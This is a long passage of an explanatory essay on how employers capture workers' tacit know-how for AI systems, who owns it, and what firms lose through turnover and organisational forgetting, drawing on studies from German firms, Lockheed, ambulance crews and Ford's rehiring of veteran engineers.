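The study is better evidence that the recipient matters than it is of how many people in a real firm would agree. More than three-quarters of the AI group still said yes, but they were giving away an hour's work on an invented problem, and their employers weren't going to use it to decide whether to keep them. The clerk would be giving fifteen years of knowledge to the firm that pays her.

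### Recording people instead of asking them

An employer can try recording what staff do instead of relying on them to share what they know. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it was installing software to capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional images of their screens. Reuters saw the internal memos, and Khaleej Times published the Reuters report as *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta said it wanted to teach AI agents how people use computers, including how they choose from drop-down menus. According to one memo, employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

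Meta said it would use the data only to train models and not to assess anyone's performance. But it was planning to lay off 10 per cent of its workforce from 20 May, and at first it gave staff no way to opt out. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Some feared the software would pick up passwords and immigration documents, and others feared they were training their replacements.

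In June Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then one of its engineers found that employees across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the programme that month. Meta had not restarted it two months later. It said participation would be optional if the programme came back. According to Business Standard, Meta has not said whether it ever trained a model on the data.

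Choosing from a menu is very different from exercising the clerk's judgment, so the programme may have captured little of the know-how that makes veterans valuable. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a more ambitious aim in another memo. He wanted agents to improve by seeing where people had felt the need to step in, and an experienced person's correction often contains the knowledge the agent lacked.

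Employers can collect such corrections without tracking anyone's keystrokes. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary use of an AI assistant already transfers expertise to whoever controls it. In the paper's example, a customer-support worker rejects an assistant's reply and writes a better one that grants the customer an approved hardship exception. The system logs both replies, and a quality team saves the better one as an example for the assistant to look up in similar cases. The pair can then become training data, and the trained model can pass what it learned to its successor.

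Each step makes the worker's contribution harder to find and remove. Deleting the logs after ninety days does not change a model the firm trained on them in the second week. If the worker leaves, she keeps her judgment but loses the prompts, examples and notes she built in the assistant, while the firm goes on using them.

The clerk in the bonus example could at least refuse the offer. A worker who corrects an AI assistant all day gets no offer, and she can withhold her expertise only by working badly or giving up a tool her job depends on. Ekelhart and colleagues explain how firms can gain expertise from such corrections, but do not measure how much they gain. The amount probably varies a great deal. Corrections to an invoicing agent would soon reveal the pallet charges, but the log would not record the clerk's phone calls to the depot.

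### Who owns know-how?

When a firm and a worker argue over who owns her know-how, they are partly arguing about different things. The firm has a strong claim to the invoices she processed and the guide she wrote on its time. What she learned by doing that work is harder to assign, because she still has it after she shares it with the firm. But she is then no longer the only person who has it, which is what the extra $6,000 paid for.

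Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, argue that wages buy a worker's labour but not the judgment the worker has developed through practice. Chen Tianhao, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, agrees that such knowledge should in principle belong to the worker. He told The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026) that employment contracts should specify who may use it and within what limits. But a firm also buys judgment when it hires an experienced person, and it often pays for the training and mistakes that produced that judgment. Qian and Yu concede that it is often hard to tell whether a skill came from the organisation or the worker developed it alone.

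Existing law gives workers little protection when firms capture their know-how. In *The Law of Employee Distillation and Cloning*, the legal scholar Yang Chen (2026) calls their position a "rights mirage". Privacy, copyright, trade-secret and contract law all seem to protect workers, but he argues that copyright and trade-secret law often favour the employer, and that contract law treats a worker's signature as consent even when she had little choice. He would allow firms to capture know-how if they tell staff, either obtain meaningful consent or bargain with them, limit how it is used, and pay for it.

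Chinese lawyers who spoke to Luo and colleagues see somewhat more protection, at least on paper. One said that a contract giving the company all work products does not let the company use an employee's personal information for AI training indefinitely. China's privacy law also requires that processing of employees' data be necessary for managing staff, though lawyers disagree about whether an AI copy of a former employee could meet that test. Proving that an AI learned from a former employee is harder, because she can no longer see the firm's systems and usually has only the AI's output as evidence.

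Ekelhart and colleagues take neither side on who owns expertise, since workers develop it with the help of colleagues, clients and the firm's own resources. They argue that no agreement can work unless somebody can find what each person contributed. They want systems to record the contributor when material is first entered, and to store general lessons separately from client details. A departing worker could then take the lessons and leave the details. This seems feasible for written prompts and examples, but there is no reliable way to remove what a model has learned in training.

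### The employer's reasons

A firm may want the clerk's knowledge on file even if it plans no dismissals, because if she falls ill in the week when the suppliers need paying, nobody else knows whom to ring. An employee of a large Beijing internet company told China Daily that valuable people take their experience with them when they leave, and that productivity suffers until new hires catch up. The employee objected only to firms that train an AI on someone without that person knowing.

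Newer staff also benefit from capture, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer support. If veterans could block all capture, they would protect their own pay partly at the expense of colleagues who earn less. Being indispensable also has drawbacks for the veteran. A firm may hesitate to promote her if no one else can do her present job, and colleagues will call her while she is on holiday.

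Recording what staff know causes less conflict when it does not single anyone out. A software engineer at a Seattle cloud company told Luo and colleagues that his team had turned its shared experience of security problems into AI skills, which now do the first check of new code. He stressed that these skills did not copy any particular person. A team's checklist still reduces what each member alone can offer, but the members can see what is in it and all of them use it.

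Firms also have a practical reason to grant the continuing control that people in Song and colleagues' study wanted, because contributors can keep their material up to date. One participant asked to be notified whenever somebody used her contribution so that she could correct anything outdated. The clerk will hear before anyone else when the haulier fixes its billing. If she left with a one-off bonus, she would have no reason to tell her old employer, but she would have a reason if it paid her $1,500 a year for as long as her guide still worked.

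## What does a firm lose when an experienced person leaves?

Suppose the clerk leaves without writing her guide, and over the next year the manufacturer pays its suppliers more and gets deliveries later. Her departure may have caused both problems. But perhaps the firm was already short of cash and paying late, so the suppliers raised their prices, and the clerk left because she was tired of apologising to them. In that case costs would have risen even if she had stayed.

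People leave failing firms, so departures and poor results tend to go together even when the departures didn't cause the poor results. The bias can run the other way in a boom, when rivals poach experienced staff from firms whose sales are rising, which makes the departures look harmless. Firms also dismiss people who do their jobs badly. Comparing firms that lost many people with firms that lost few mixes all these cases together.

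To get round the problem, researchers look for departures unrelated to how the firm was doing, and sudden deaths are the clearest case.

### Unexpected deaths in small German firms

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used German social security records to study what happened after about 34,000 workers died. All were under 65, worked full-time, and had had no hospital stays or long sick leave in the previous five years, so most of the deaths were sudden, such as from accidents or strokes. The researchers chose employers with 3 to 30 full-time staff because the effect of one death on average pay is hard to detect in a large workforce.

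The researchers matched each of these firms with a similar firm where a worker of the same age, sex and education, and with similar pay, had not died. Before the deaths, pay and employment had moved in parallel in the two groups. Afterwards, firms in both groups were equally likely to have a worker die, so the firms in the first group do not seem to have been unusually dangerous or stressful.

A year after a death, the firms still had 0.34 fewer staff than the comparison firms, although they had hired 0.40 more people. The remaining full-time staff earned €187 more that year, about 0.7 per cent, and were 0.43 percentage points more likely to stay with the firm. Over five years, the coworkers' extra pay came to €4,241 per death, or 13 per cent of what the person who died had earned in a year. If a firm could hire an equally good replacement at the going wage, a death would not affect anyone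 else's pay.

Pay rose and more people stayed, so the firms must have wanted their remaining staff more than before. If pay had risen because grief or fear made people harder to keep, more of them would have left.

To get from the pay rise to the cost of replacing someone, Jäger and colleagues used an economic model. A firm that is one person short can hire someone, or it can raise pay so that fewer of its existing staff leave. It will use both methods until an extra worker costs the same either way, so what it pays existing staff reveals what hiring would cost:

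w_I − w_m = [η / (1 + η)] × c′

Here w_I is the pay of existing staff, w_m is the market wage, and c′ is the cost of hiring one more person, excluding wages. The elasticity η measures how strongly staff respond when the firm pays them more than the market wage. Jäger and colleagues estimate η at between 0.3 and 0.4, so existing staff get roughly a quarter of the replacement cost as extra pay each year. On those figures, the clerk, who earns $6,000 a year above her market wage, would cost between $21,000 and $26,000 to replace.

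The pay rise alone does not show how large the cost is. If each hire cost €50,000 however many people the firm took on, the firm would hire a replacement and leave pay unchanged. In the model, pay rises only if each additional hire costs more than the last, perhaps because experienced staff can train only so many beginners at once. Jäger and colleagues therefore had to fit the model to the changes in pay, hiring and retention, and their estimate of the cost depends on their assumptions.

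They put the cost of replacing a worker at between 65 and 278 per cent of annual pay. The lowest figure allows for the possibility that coworkers earned more partly because they worked longer hours, which most of the records don't include. Another assumption, about how much competition the firms faced, gave 440 per cent but also implied that new staff earned a large negative wage.

A rougher calculation is possible without the model. Over five years, firms paid each remaining worker an average of €534 more and got an extra 0.022 years of work from each, or about eight days. That is about €24,300 per additional year of work, or roughly one annual salary. By contrast, surveys of what firms spend on hiring and training usually find about one month's pay.

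Jäger and colleagues think surveys miss the time newcomers need to pick up a firm's tacit knowledge. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it, and their records contain no data on output or on what anybody knew. They also point out that surveys leave out the extra pay for remaining staff and the time needed to learn whether a new person suits the job.

Replacement costs were about twice as high where few people nearby did the same kind of work. This estimate is uncertain because the underlying difference in coworkers' pay rises (€187 against €122) could be due to chance. Length of service also seems to matter, since only the deaths of people with more than ten years at the firm had a clear effect on coworkers' pay over the full five years. This is the study's closest measure of the loss of an experienced person.

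The effect also depended on the coworkers' occupations. Those in the same broad occupation as the person who died got a rise of €224 in the first year, compared with €152 for everyone else, and only they became more likely to stay. When a manager died, staff in other occupations tended to earn less, though this estimate is imprecise. Colleagues who can take over some of the person's work become more valuable, while those who relied on the person's decisions may become less productive.

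Some of the rise came from promotions. Coworkers in the same occupation who had earned less than the person who died gained €290, compared with €104 for those who had earned more. Moves into better-paid occupations account for at most about a third of the average rise, but the records don't show promotions within the same occupation.

These firms had an average of 14 employees, so the person who died may often have been the only one who knew how to do a particular job. A large company with six accounts clerks would probably lose less when one of them left.

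### Skill that works best in one place

In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used tax and patent records to follow American inventors whose co-inventor had died prematurely. Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning about 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have. Their patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were down by about 15 per cent.

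The losses came mainly from close-knit teams, and a partnership was more valuable the longer the partners had worked together. The surviving inventor still had her own talent and training, but part of her skill had been in working with one particular person. In the equation for codified and practice-based knowledge, the two inventors were complements, whereas most of the German coworkers in the same occupation were closer to substitutes.

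Huckman and Pisano studied cardiac surgeons, many of whom operated at more than one hospital during the same period. By comparing each surgeon's results across hospitals, they could separate the surgeon's talent from the effect of the workplace. A surgeon's patients were less likely to die at a hospital where the surgeon had recently done more operations. More operations at other hospitals made no clear difference.

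A surgeon brings the same manual skill and training to both hospitals, so something he gained from practice must have been specific to one of them. Huckman and Pisano had preliminary evidence that it was familiarity with the hospital's own resources, but they could not say how much came from knowing the nurses and how much from knowing the equipment. A hospital that loses such a surgeon cannot fully replace him with one who has done as many operations elsewhere. The surgeon also loses this hospital-specific advantage when he moves, which may be one reason experienced people stay.

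Similarly, the clerk could probably spot a false invoice at another manufacturer once she had learned what its normal invoices looked like. But what she knows about the pallets wouldn't help her there unless the new firm used the same haulier.

### Handing over before leaving

When a bank lends to very small businesses, much depends on the loan officer. According to a World Bank article on a study of such lending, the owners often keep no formal accounts, have little collateral, and know nobody with sound finances who could guarantee the loan. So the officer has to judge for herself what the business earns and whether the owner will repay.

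Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, studied borrowers whose loan officer was absent or had left for reasons unrelated to the borrowers. They were less likely to get a new loan from the bank and more likely to apply to other banks, miss payments or default. An earlier draft, *Does Soft Information Matters?* (2011), put the increase in missed and late payments at 15 per cent.

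The losses were smaller when the bank knew about the absence in advance, as with maternity leave. An officer who will be away in three months can introduce her replacement to the borrowers and explain which of them always pay late after a poor harvest but do pay. Losses were also smaller when an officer resigned. Drexler and Schoar argue that people who resign have more incentive to pass on what they know than people who are dismissed, perhaps because they want a good reference.

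This comparison between kinds of departure is less reliable than the main result. Borrowers may wait for an officer on maternity leave because they expect her back, and officers who resign may differ from those who fall ill. But the comparison fits the clerk's case, since a firm that dismissed her without notice would give her no time or reason to hand anything over.

Even a perfect handover might not have prevented every missed payment. Schoar told MIT News that how a bank treats its customers affects how they repay, so their creditworthiness is not fixed. Some borrowers probably paid on time partly because they knew the officer and did not want to let her down, and a file cannot transfer that relationship to her successor. Similarly, the woman at the haulier's depot might not do an AI agent the favours she does for the clerk.

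### Why turnover looks almost harmless on average

Firms with high turnover (the rate at which staff leave and are replaced) do only slightly worse on average than other firms, according to meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. If losing one person can cost a year's pay, we would expect a much larger difference.

Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013), in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, found an average correlation of −0.03 between turnover and firm performance across 48 samples. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and −1 would mean that performance fell in perfect step as turnover rose. Park and Shaw (2013) found −0.15 in a separate meta-analysis. Hancock, Allen and Soelberg (2016), in *Collective turnover*, combined and updated the earlier work, collecting 159 studies, and found −0.04.

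The table shows how small the correlations in these meta-analyses are. For each correlation, it gives how often the firm with higher turnover would also perform worse if two firms were picked at random. If turnover and performance were unrelated, this would happen 50 times in 100. The figures assume that turnover and performance both follow a bell curve.

| What researchers compared with turnover | Correlation | Times in 100 that the firm with higher turnover does worse |
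|---|---|---|
| Overall performance, 48 samples | −0.03 | 51 |
| Overall performance, collection of 159 studies | −0.04 | 51 |
| Customer outcomes, collection of 159 studies | −0.14 | 54 |
| Overall performance, Park and Shaw | −0.15 | 55 |
| Service quality, collection of 159 studies | −0.22 | 57 |
| Innovation, collection of 159 studies | −0.23 | 57 |

Even by Park and Shaw's figure, differences in turnover account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in performance. With a correlation of −0.03, they account for less than 0.1 per cent.

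The averages differ partly because they draw on different studies. Only 29 studies of turnover and performance appeared in all three meta-analyses published in 2013, while more than 90 papers appeared in just one. The samples also mixed several kinds of departure. Park and Shaw found a clear negative relationship for resignations and staff cuts, but almost none for dismissals, which often remove poor performers.

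The relationship between turnover and performance is weak for profits, which depend on much besides staff, and stronger for results that staff influence directly, such as service quality. In the 2013 analysis, it was also stronger for managers (−0.08) than for employees in general. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if departing staff take know-how with them, but treating staff badly could also cause both high turnover and poor service.

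Firms that were already failing can distort all of these averages. In the collection of 159 studies, for example, turnover had a correlation of 0.35 with other changes in personnel, such as transfers and discharges. Hancock and colleagues suggest that leaving is contagious, because people who see colleagues find better jobs start to look for one themselves. But a bad manager or a shrinking business would also drive out several people at once, so the correlation by itself is weak evidence of contagion. After the unexpected deaths in Germany, coworkers became slightly more likely to stay. That finding is compatible with the correlation because, as Jäger and colleagues point out, a colleague who moves to a rival can recruit his friends.

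Many researchers have also looked for an ideal level of turnover, above zero but not too high. The usual test fits a curve of this form:

performance = a₁ × turnover + a₂ × turnover²

If a₁ is positive and a₂ is negative, the curve is an upside-down U, so a little turnover helps and a lot does harm. Hancock and colleagues ran a related test on 35 studies whose authors had supplied the data. They report a curved relationship that may look like an upside-down U. However, their squared term was positive, which normally means that the curve bends the other way and the damage levels off as turnover rises. The term was also only 0.004, so it explains less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the variation in performance, which is too little for a manager to use in choosing a turnover target.

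There are better reasons to think that some turnover helps. Zubanov and Shakina (2023), in *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover*, start by observing that firms and new staff often misjudge whether they suit each other. People who suit the job badly are more likely to leave, and their replacements on average suit it better.

In a hypothetical shop with 20 staff, ten suit the job well and sell 50 per cent more than the ten who suit it badly. Four people leave, three of them badly suited. Each of the four replacements has an even chance of suiting the job, so on average two do, and the shop now has nine badly suited staff instead of ten. In Zubanov and Shakina's model, this raises output by about 2 per cent. But the shop would lose that gain in the first year if the disruption from each departure reduced output by a tenth of what one worker produces in a year.

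The benefit also runs out as more people leave. If all 20 left, their replacements would be just as mixed a group, and the shop would have gone through 20 disruptive departures without any gain. The benefit disappears sooner if the best people leave first, which can happen because they get the most offers from other firms.

Zubanov and Shakina applied the model to two retail chains. In one, the costs and benefits of turnover among sales staff roughly cancelled out. In the other, they found no benefits, and turnover cost about 1 per cent of net sales. The second chain relied more on what its staff knew, paid them better, and chose and trained them more carefully, so it had more knowledge to lose and fewer badly suited staff whose departure would help. Two firms are too few to establish a rule, and this explanation comes from interviews with their top managers. In both chains, though, sales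 fell after store managers left.

A low average cost of turnover is therefore a poor guide to what the clerk's employer would lose. The average includes shop assistants who quit in their first month because they hated the work, whereas someone who stays fifteen years is probably better suited to the job.

### What exactly went out of the door?

When the clerk leaves, the manufacturer loses the facts she never wrote down and her ability to spot false invoices. It also loses a capable and careful worker, who would have been good at the job even in her first year, and the goodwill of a woman at a depot. It then has to pay for advertising, interviews, and the months in which her successor is slow.

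None of these studies can separate those parts of the loss. The estimate from German firms is a single sum covering all of them, and it would be the same whether the workers who died were hard to replace because of what they knew or because few good people applied. The surgeon study comes closest to removing the effect of talent, since it compares each surgeon with himself, but it doesn't separate knowledge of the hospital from relationships inside it. The loan-officer study suggests that passing on information reduces the damage, though officers who do this usually introduce their successors as well. Data on output, which researchers have for some factories and ambulance crews, can show more directly whether the work itself got worse.

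This division matters a great deal to a firm that is thinking of replacing the clerk with an AI agent. The firm would not have to advertise the job or wait to see whether the agent suited it, so a replacement cost of 65 to 278 per cent of her salary may be far too high. But the agent would know no more about the pallets than a newcomer would, and it would be less likely to hear about them from a colleague over lunch. The firm can therefore avoid most of the replacement cost if it is mainly recruitment, but not if it is mainly the loss of local know-how, because the firm would still overpay bills without noticing.

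## Do whole organisations forget how to do things?

A factory that stops making a product for a year may need more hours of labour per unit when it restarts, even with the same machines and drawings. Researchers call this organisational forgetting, the decline over time of what an organisation gained from past production. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, points out that a firm can forget even if none of its workers do, because experienced people leave and beginners replace them.

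*Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) notes that firms also lose records, technologies become obsolete, and ties between colleagues decay. Researchers can seldom watch any of this happen. They usually have figures for output and hours worked, and they infer forgetting when hours per unit rise and nothing else seems to explain the increase. Most of the dispute is therefore about other possible explanations.

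### A learning curve that can slip back

In 1936 T. P. Wright showed that aircraft took less labour and material to build as a factory built more of them. His estimates led engineers to adopt the "20 per cent learning curve", on which labour per unit falls by 20 per cent each time total output doubles. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. As an equation:

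L = A × K^b

Here L is the labour needed for the next unit, A is the labour the first unit took, and K is the firm's experience. For a 20 per cent curve, b is about −0.32.

In the simplest version, K is the number of units the firm has built so far, so it can never fall. An aircraft from twenty years ago counts as much as one from last month, even if everyone who built it has retired. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced a version in which experience fades:

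K this month = δ × (K last month) + last month's output

δ is the share of its experience that a firm keeps each month. If a firm loses 5 per cent a month, δ is 0.95. After a year without production, the firm has 54 per cent of its experience left (0.95 to the power 12). Its next unit takes about 22 per cent more labour than the last one before the pause, because 0.54 to the power −0.32 is 1.22.

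The damage depends on both how fast the firm forgets and how steep its learning curve is. The table also shows the effect on a steeper curve, where doubling experience cuts labour by 35 per cent.

| Experience lost each month | Left after a year without production | Extra labour per unit, 20% curve | Extra labour per unit, 35% curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 4% | 8% |
| 4% | 61% | 17% | 36% |
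| 5% | 54% | 22% | 47% |
| 10% | 28% | 50% | 119% |

Forgetting can raise costs even if production never stops. If a firm builds ten units a month and forgets 5 per cent of its experience each month, K levels off at 200, because the ten units it adds replace the ten it loses. If orders then fall to five a month, K falls gradually towards 100. If labour per unit drops 20 per cent each time K doubles, this halving means each unit eventually takes 25 per cent more labour. Without forgetting, labour per unit would have kept falling, though more slowly.

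Researchers also disagree about whether the falling costs come from learning. According to Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and proposed three explanations for it. Costs may also fall because a growing factory buys better machines. If something other than learning lowered costs, a later rise may have nothing to do with forgetting.

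### The Liberty ships

The first evidence came from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. Argote, Beckman and Epple found that the yards' experience faded rapidly, faster than Benkard later found in aircraft production. But they found no clear sign that turnover contributed, which is puzzling if the experience was lost because experienced workers left.

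Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from the original records in the National Archives. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller than earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate "may well be zero".

The new data let Thompson account for changes in what the yards were building. Suppose a yard has built fifty cargo ships and then switches to a design that needs 30 per cent more work. Hours per ship will jump, and a researcher who treats all the ships as identical will think the yard has forgotten something. In *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013) explain that workers may also wrongly apply habits from one product to another, and that the resulting loss of productivity can look like forgetting.

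Thompson's estimates deserve more weight than the earlier ones because he used fuller records of the same shipbuilding programme. The Liberty ships are still the best-known case of organisational forgetting, but they are now weak evidence for it.

### The airliner that got harder to build

Steady production makes forgetting hard to detect. A firm that builds the same number of identical aircraft every month will have much the same costs whether it learns fast and forgets a little or learns more slowly and forgets nothing. Benkard therefore chose to study the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner whose output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Lockheed gave him the labour hours for nearly all of the 250 it built between 1970 and 1984.

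At first, labour hours per plane fell much as a learning curve would predict. Plane 112, which Lockheed built in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at plane 181, completed in March 1980.

Lockheed's hours per plane peaked when output was high again after the slump. If the firm had kept idle workers on the payroll, hours should have peaked when output was lowest. Benkard thinks the peak came late because a firm that lays people off in a slump often cannot get them back when orders recover, and has to train new ones.

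Lockheed's contract with its machinists' union probably made the problem worse. When the company laid people off, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones, who could in turn displace others. When a job opened up, the company had to fill it from within if it could, which left another job to fill. One opening could affect as many as ten positions, so a single departure could leave several of the remaining workers doing unfamiliar jobs.

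Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 96 per cent of its experience from one month to the next, or 61 per cent over a year. Doubling experience reduced labour per plane by 35 to 40 per cent, so forgetting added substantially to the labour needed. By his estimates, building a single model at 40 planes a year instead of 20 would have cut average labour per plane by 13 per cent, because workers would have had less time to forget what they had learned.

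Part of the rise in hours came instead from a shorter version of the plane, which Lockheed began building in 1978. Only about 70 per cent of Lockheed's experience with the standard plane carried over, and the first of the shorter planes took about 25 per cent more labour than a standard one would have.

The new version could even explain most of the rise. Benkard also tried an ordinary learning curve with one adjustment for all the planes built after the new version arrived, and overall it fitted the data almost as well as his full model with forgetting. He rejected it because hours had started rising before the new version existed and kept rising for about two years after its introduction, while Lockheed was building the same range of models. That is a good reason to think the new version did not cause the whole rise, but it does not prove that forgetting caused the rest.

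### What happened around strikes

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that disruptions explain much of what earlier researchers attributed to forgetting. Nickelsburg and Pilarski knew of such disruptions from analysing the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. Parts arrived late, and airlines with grounded planes sometimes demanded spare parts from unfinished ones. Both problems increase the hours needed to build a plane, even when everyone knows how to build it.

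Their model of the MD-80 included parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, it closely tracked the plane's actual costs, including a rise when the company increased output to meet new orders. They then applied the model to the L-1011 and found a much smaller role for forgetting than Benkard had. This result is less secure because they had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute measure. But Benkard also lacked detailed data on materials, so his estimate may include the effects of shortages.

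Kleiner and colleagues also used strikes to test for forgetting. During a strike, workers were away from the line, while managers and supervisors stayed and did some of the production work. At both companies, costs rose slightly just after a strike and then quickly returned to normal. They also rose slightly just before a strike, which forgetting cannot explain.

Benkard's estimates do not predict a large jump in labour per plane after a strike. Even if production stopped completely for three months, the rise would be only about 8 per cent. The quick recovery is harder to reconcile with his estimates, because a firm that went back to its previous rate of output would need about 17 months to regain half of the experience it had lost.

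A strike is a weak test of forgetting, though, because most strikers return to their old jobs, and in these cases the managers had kept working on the planes. Lockheed's slump lasted much longer and involved layoffs, and many of the people on the line afterwards were new to their jobs. Lockheed probably did forget something, but 4 per cent a month looks too high.

The 1977 strike at Lockheed does not fully explain the rise in hours. The few planes Lockheed built during the strike came at the very start of the rise, but output was already low, so the strike had little effect on the production schedule. Hours did not reach their second peak until March 1980. Benkard tried several ways of adding the strike to his model and found no lasting effect.

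### Ambulance crews, one paramedic at a time

A factory can forget how to do things because people leave or because those who stay get out of practice, and figures for the whole factory cannot show which happened. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two causes by following individual paramedics at ambulance companies in Mississippi. They had records of about 613,000 calls to accidents and other injuries from 1991 to 2005, and measured performance using those from 2001 onwards.

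The researchers measured the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Experienced paramedics find faster routes, diagnose injuries more quickly and need less advice by radio or phone. Companies send the closest free ambulance, so experienced crews do not get the easier patients. The researchers also adjusted for the type of injury, the treatment given, the time of day and the area.

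Treating each company as a single unit, David and Brachet estimated that about 70 per cent of its experience survived from one quarter to the next, and only about 25 per cent survived a year. When they estimated separate rates for people who had stayed and people who had left, they found that the company kept 77 per cent of a stayer's past experience each quarter, but only 37 per cent of a leaver's.

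So getting out of practice caused a loss of 23 percentage points, and leaving added another 40. At those rates, a company would still benefit after a year from about 35 per cent of a paramedic's past experience if the paramedic stayed, but only 2 per cent if the paramedic left. David and Brachet calculate that turnover accounts for about 62 per cent of the forgetting when a beginner replaces an average paramedic.

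The finding that turnover matters about twice as much as lost practice depends on adjusting for the details of each call. With the fewest adjustments, the two effects were nearly equal. The estimate with more adjustments is more believable because injuries differ so much, but "twice" is only a rough figure.

The study also suggests an answer to the puzzle of the Liberty ships. Earlier researchers had only the rates at which firms hired and lost workers. An ambulance company that loses a paramedic with fifteen years' experience can have the same turnover rate as one that loses a paramedic who started last month. When David and Brachet added hiring and leaving rates to their own analysis and allowed for differences between areas, the rates had almost no effect. Researchers with only those rates could easily have concluded that turnover did not matter.

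Losing three-quarters of a company's experience in a year does less damage than one might expect, because experience makes paramedics only slightly faster. A paramedic with 50 per cent more experience reached the hospital only about 40 seconds sooner, and each extra day since a paramedic's last trauma call added about one second. Even short delays may harm a badly injured patient, but the researchers could not check this because Mississippi did not collect the necessary records.

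### Pizza stores and a factory that did not forget

Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, found that the cost of each pizza fell as a pizza store gained experience, but that the experience faded quickly in this business, where staff seldom stay long. They followed 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. The stores had ten different owners, all franchisees of the same corporation.

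Stores learned from other stores only if they had the same owner. The corporation presumably gave every store the same instructions, so the improvements must have spread some other way. Owners and managers who dealt with several stores may have passed them on in person, much as the copier technicians did over breakfast. Knowledge that spreads only through such contacts is easy to lose when people leave.

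Egelman and colleagues looked for forgetting at an overseas factory that makes high-technology hardware for an American company. Using ten years of weekly data, along with surveys and long visits to the production floor, they found no evidence that knowledge faded. The factory also quickly applied knowledge from older generations of its main product to newer ones.

Of the eight earlier studies on one list, six found significant forgetting and two found little or none. The six include Benkard's study, so the true balance is less one-sided than six to two. Still, there is little reason to expect the same rate of forgetting in pizza stores, shipyards and electronics factories.

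### When a firm is likely to forget

Long pauses are the most obvious danger, but some skills survive them much better than others. For the laboratory experiment in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, Bailey (1989) paid people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then brought them back up to 114 days later. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away. Bailey writes that people can forget much of a procedure, such as operating a computer, but may hardly forget continuous control skills, such as riding a bicycle, at all.

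This is good news for firms, but only while the people with the skills still work there. A cyclist's balance, Polanyi's example of what people cannot put into words, is also what she is least likely to lose during a break. People forget the order of steps in a rarely used procedure sooner, but somebody can write it down.

High turnover is the best-supported cause of organisational forgetting. In the aircraft, ship and franchise cases that Benkard knew of, the work was labour-intensive, individual workers did much of the learning, and many of them left. He offered this explanation only as a hypothesis, and Thompson has since weakened the evidence from the ships, but the ambulance study supports it with records of individual people.

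Poor documentation should make both kinds of loss worse. David and Brachet argue that without records, existing staff cannot refresh their memories and new staff cannot learn what the firm already knew, but they did not test this. *Organizational forgetting Part II*, a literature review, identifies an unresolved conflict between studies that credit technology and written procedures with preventing loss and studies that credit social networks. Both could be right, since a manual can record the order of the steps while colleagues remember the reasons for them.

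Reorganisations and changes of leadership can cause a different kind of forgetting. UT Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) reports that Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler blame both, along with turnover and complacency, for repeated serious mistakes. After a long period without a serious error, managers may stop paying attention to safety, so that nobody insists on safe practice even though the staff may still know exactly what to do.

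The strike evidence suggests that keeping managers who know the work can limit the damage when workers are away. No study here compares firms that kept such managers with firms that also lost them, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The benefit probably depends on how recently the managers did the work themselves.

A firm that gives a task to AI agents may create a long pause in its staff's practice, even though production continues. Once an agent matches all the manufacturer's invoices, the staff's experience of matching them shrinks each month in the equation, and no new experience replaces it. None of these studies involved AI, so nobody can yet say how fast that would happen in an accounts office. If the agent failed in the first few months, a controller who once matched invoices herself could take over. If she had left along with the clerks, or the agent had run without trouble for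 five years, the firm might have nobody able to do the work.

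## What happened at firms that replaced experienced staff with AI?

The manufacturer could replace its clerk with an AI agent, overpay the haulier for a year, and then ask the clerk to come back. Some real companies have similarly relied on automated systems and later hired experienced people. Lost know-how may be one reason, but the AI may also have been poor at the work, customers may have complained, business may have grown, or the firm may have cut jobs for reasons that had little to do with AI.

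### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the carmaker had taken on 350 veteran engineers, known inside the company as "gray beards", after its automated quality systems fell short. They did not say that Ford had replaced these 350 people with AI and then rehired them, though the story soon circulated in that form. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, Ford hired them over three years. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers, but Ford gave no breakdown. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants…*, reports that Ford "hired or promoted" the 350, so some of them may never have left. Ford's own account of its quality drive (Ford, 2026) puts the number hired at roughly 300.

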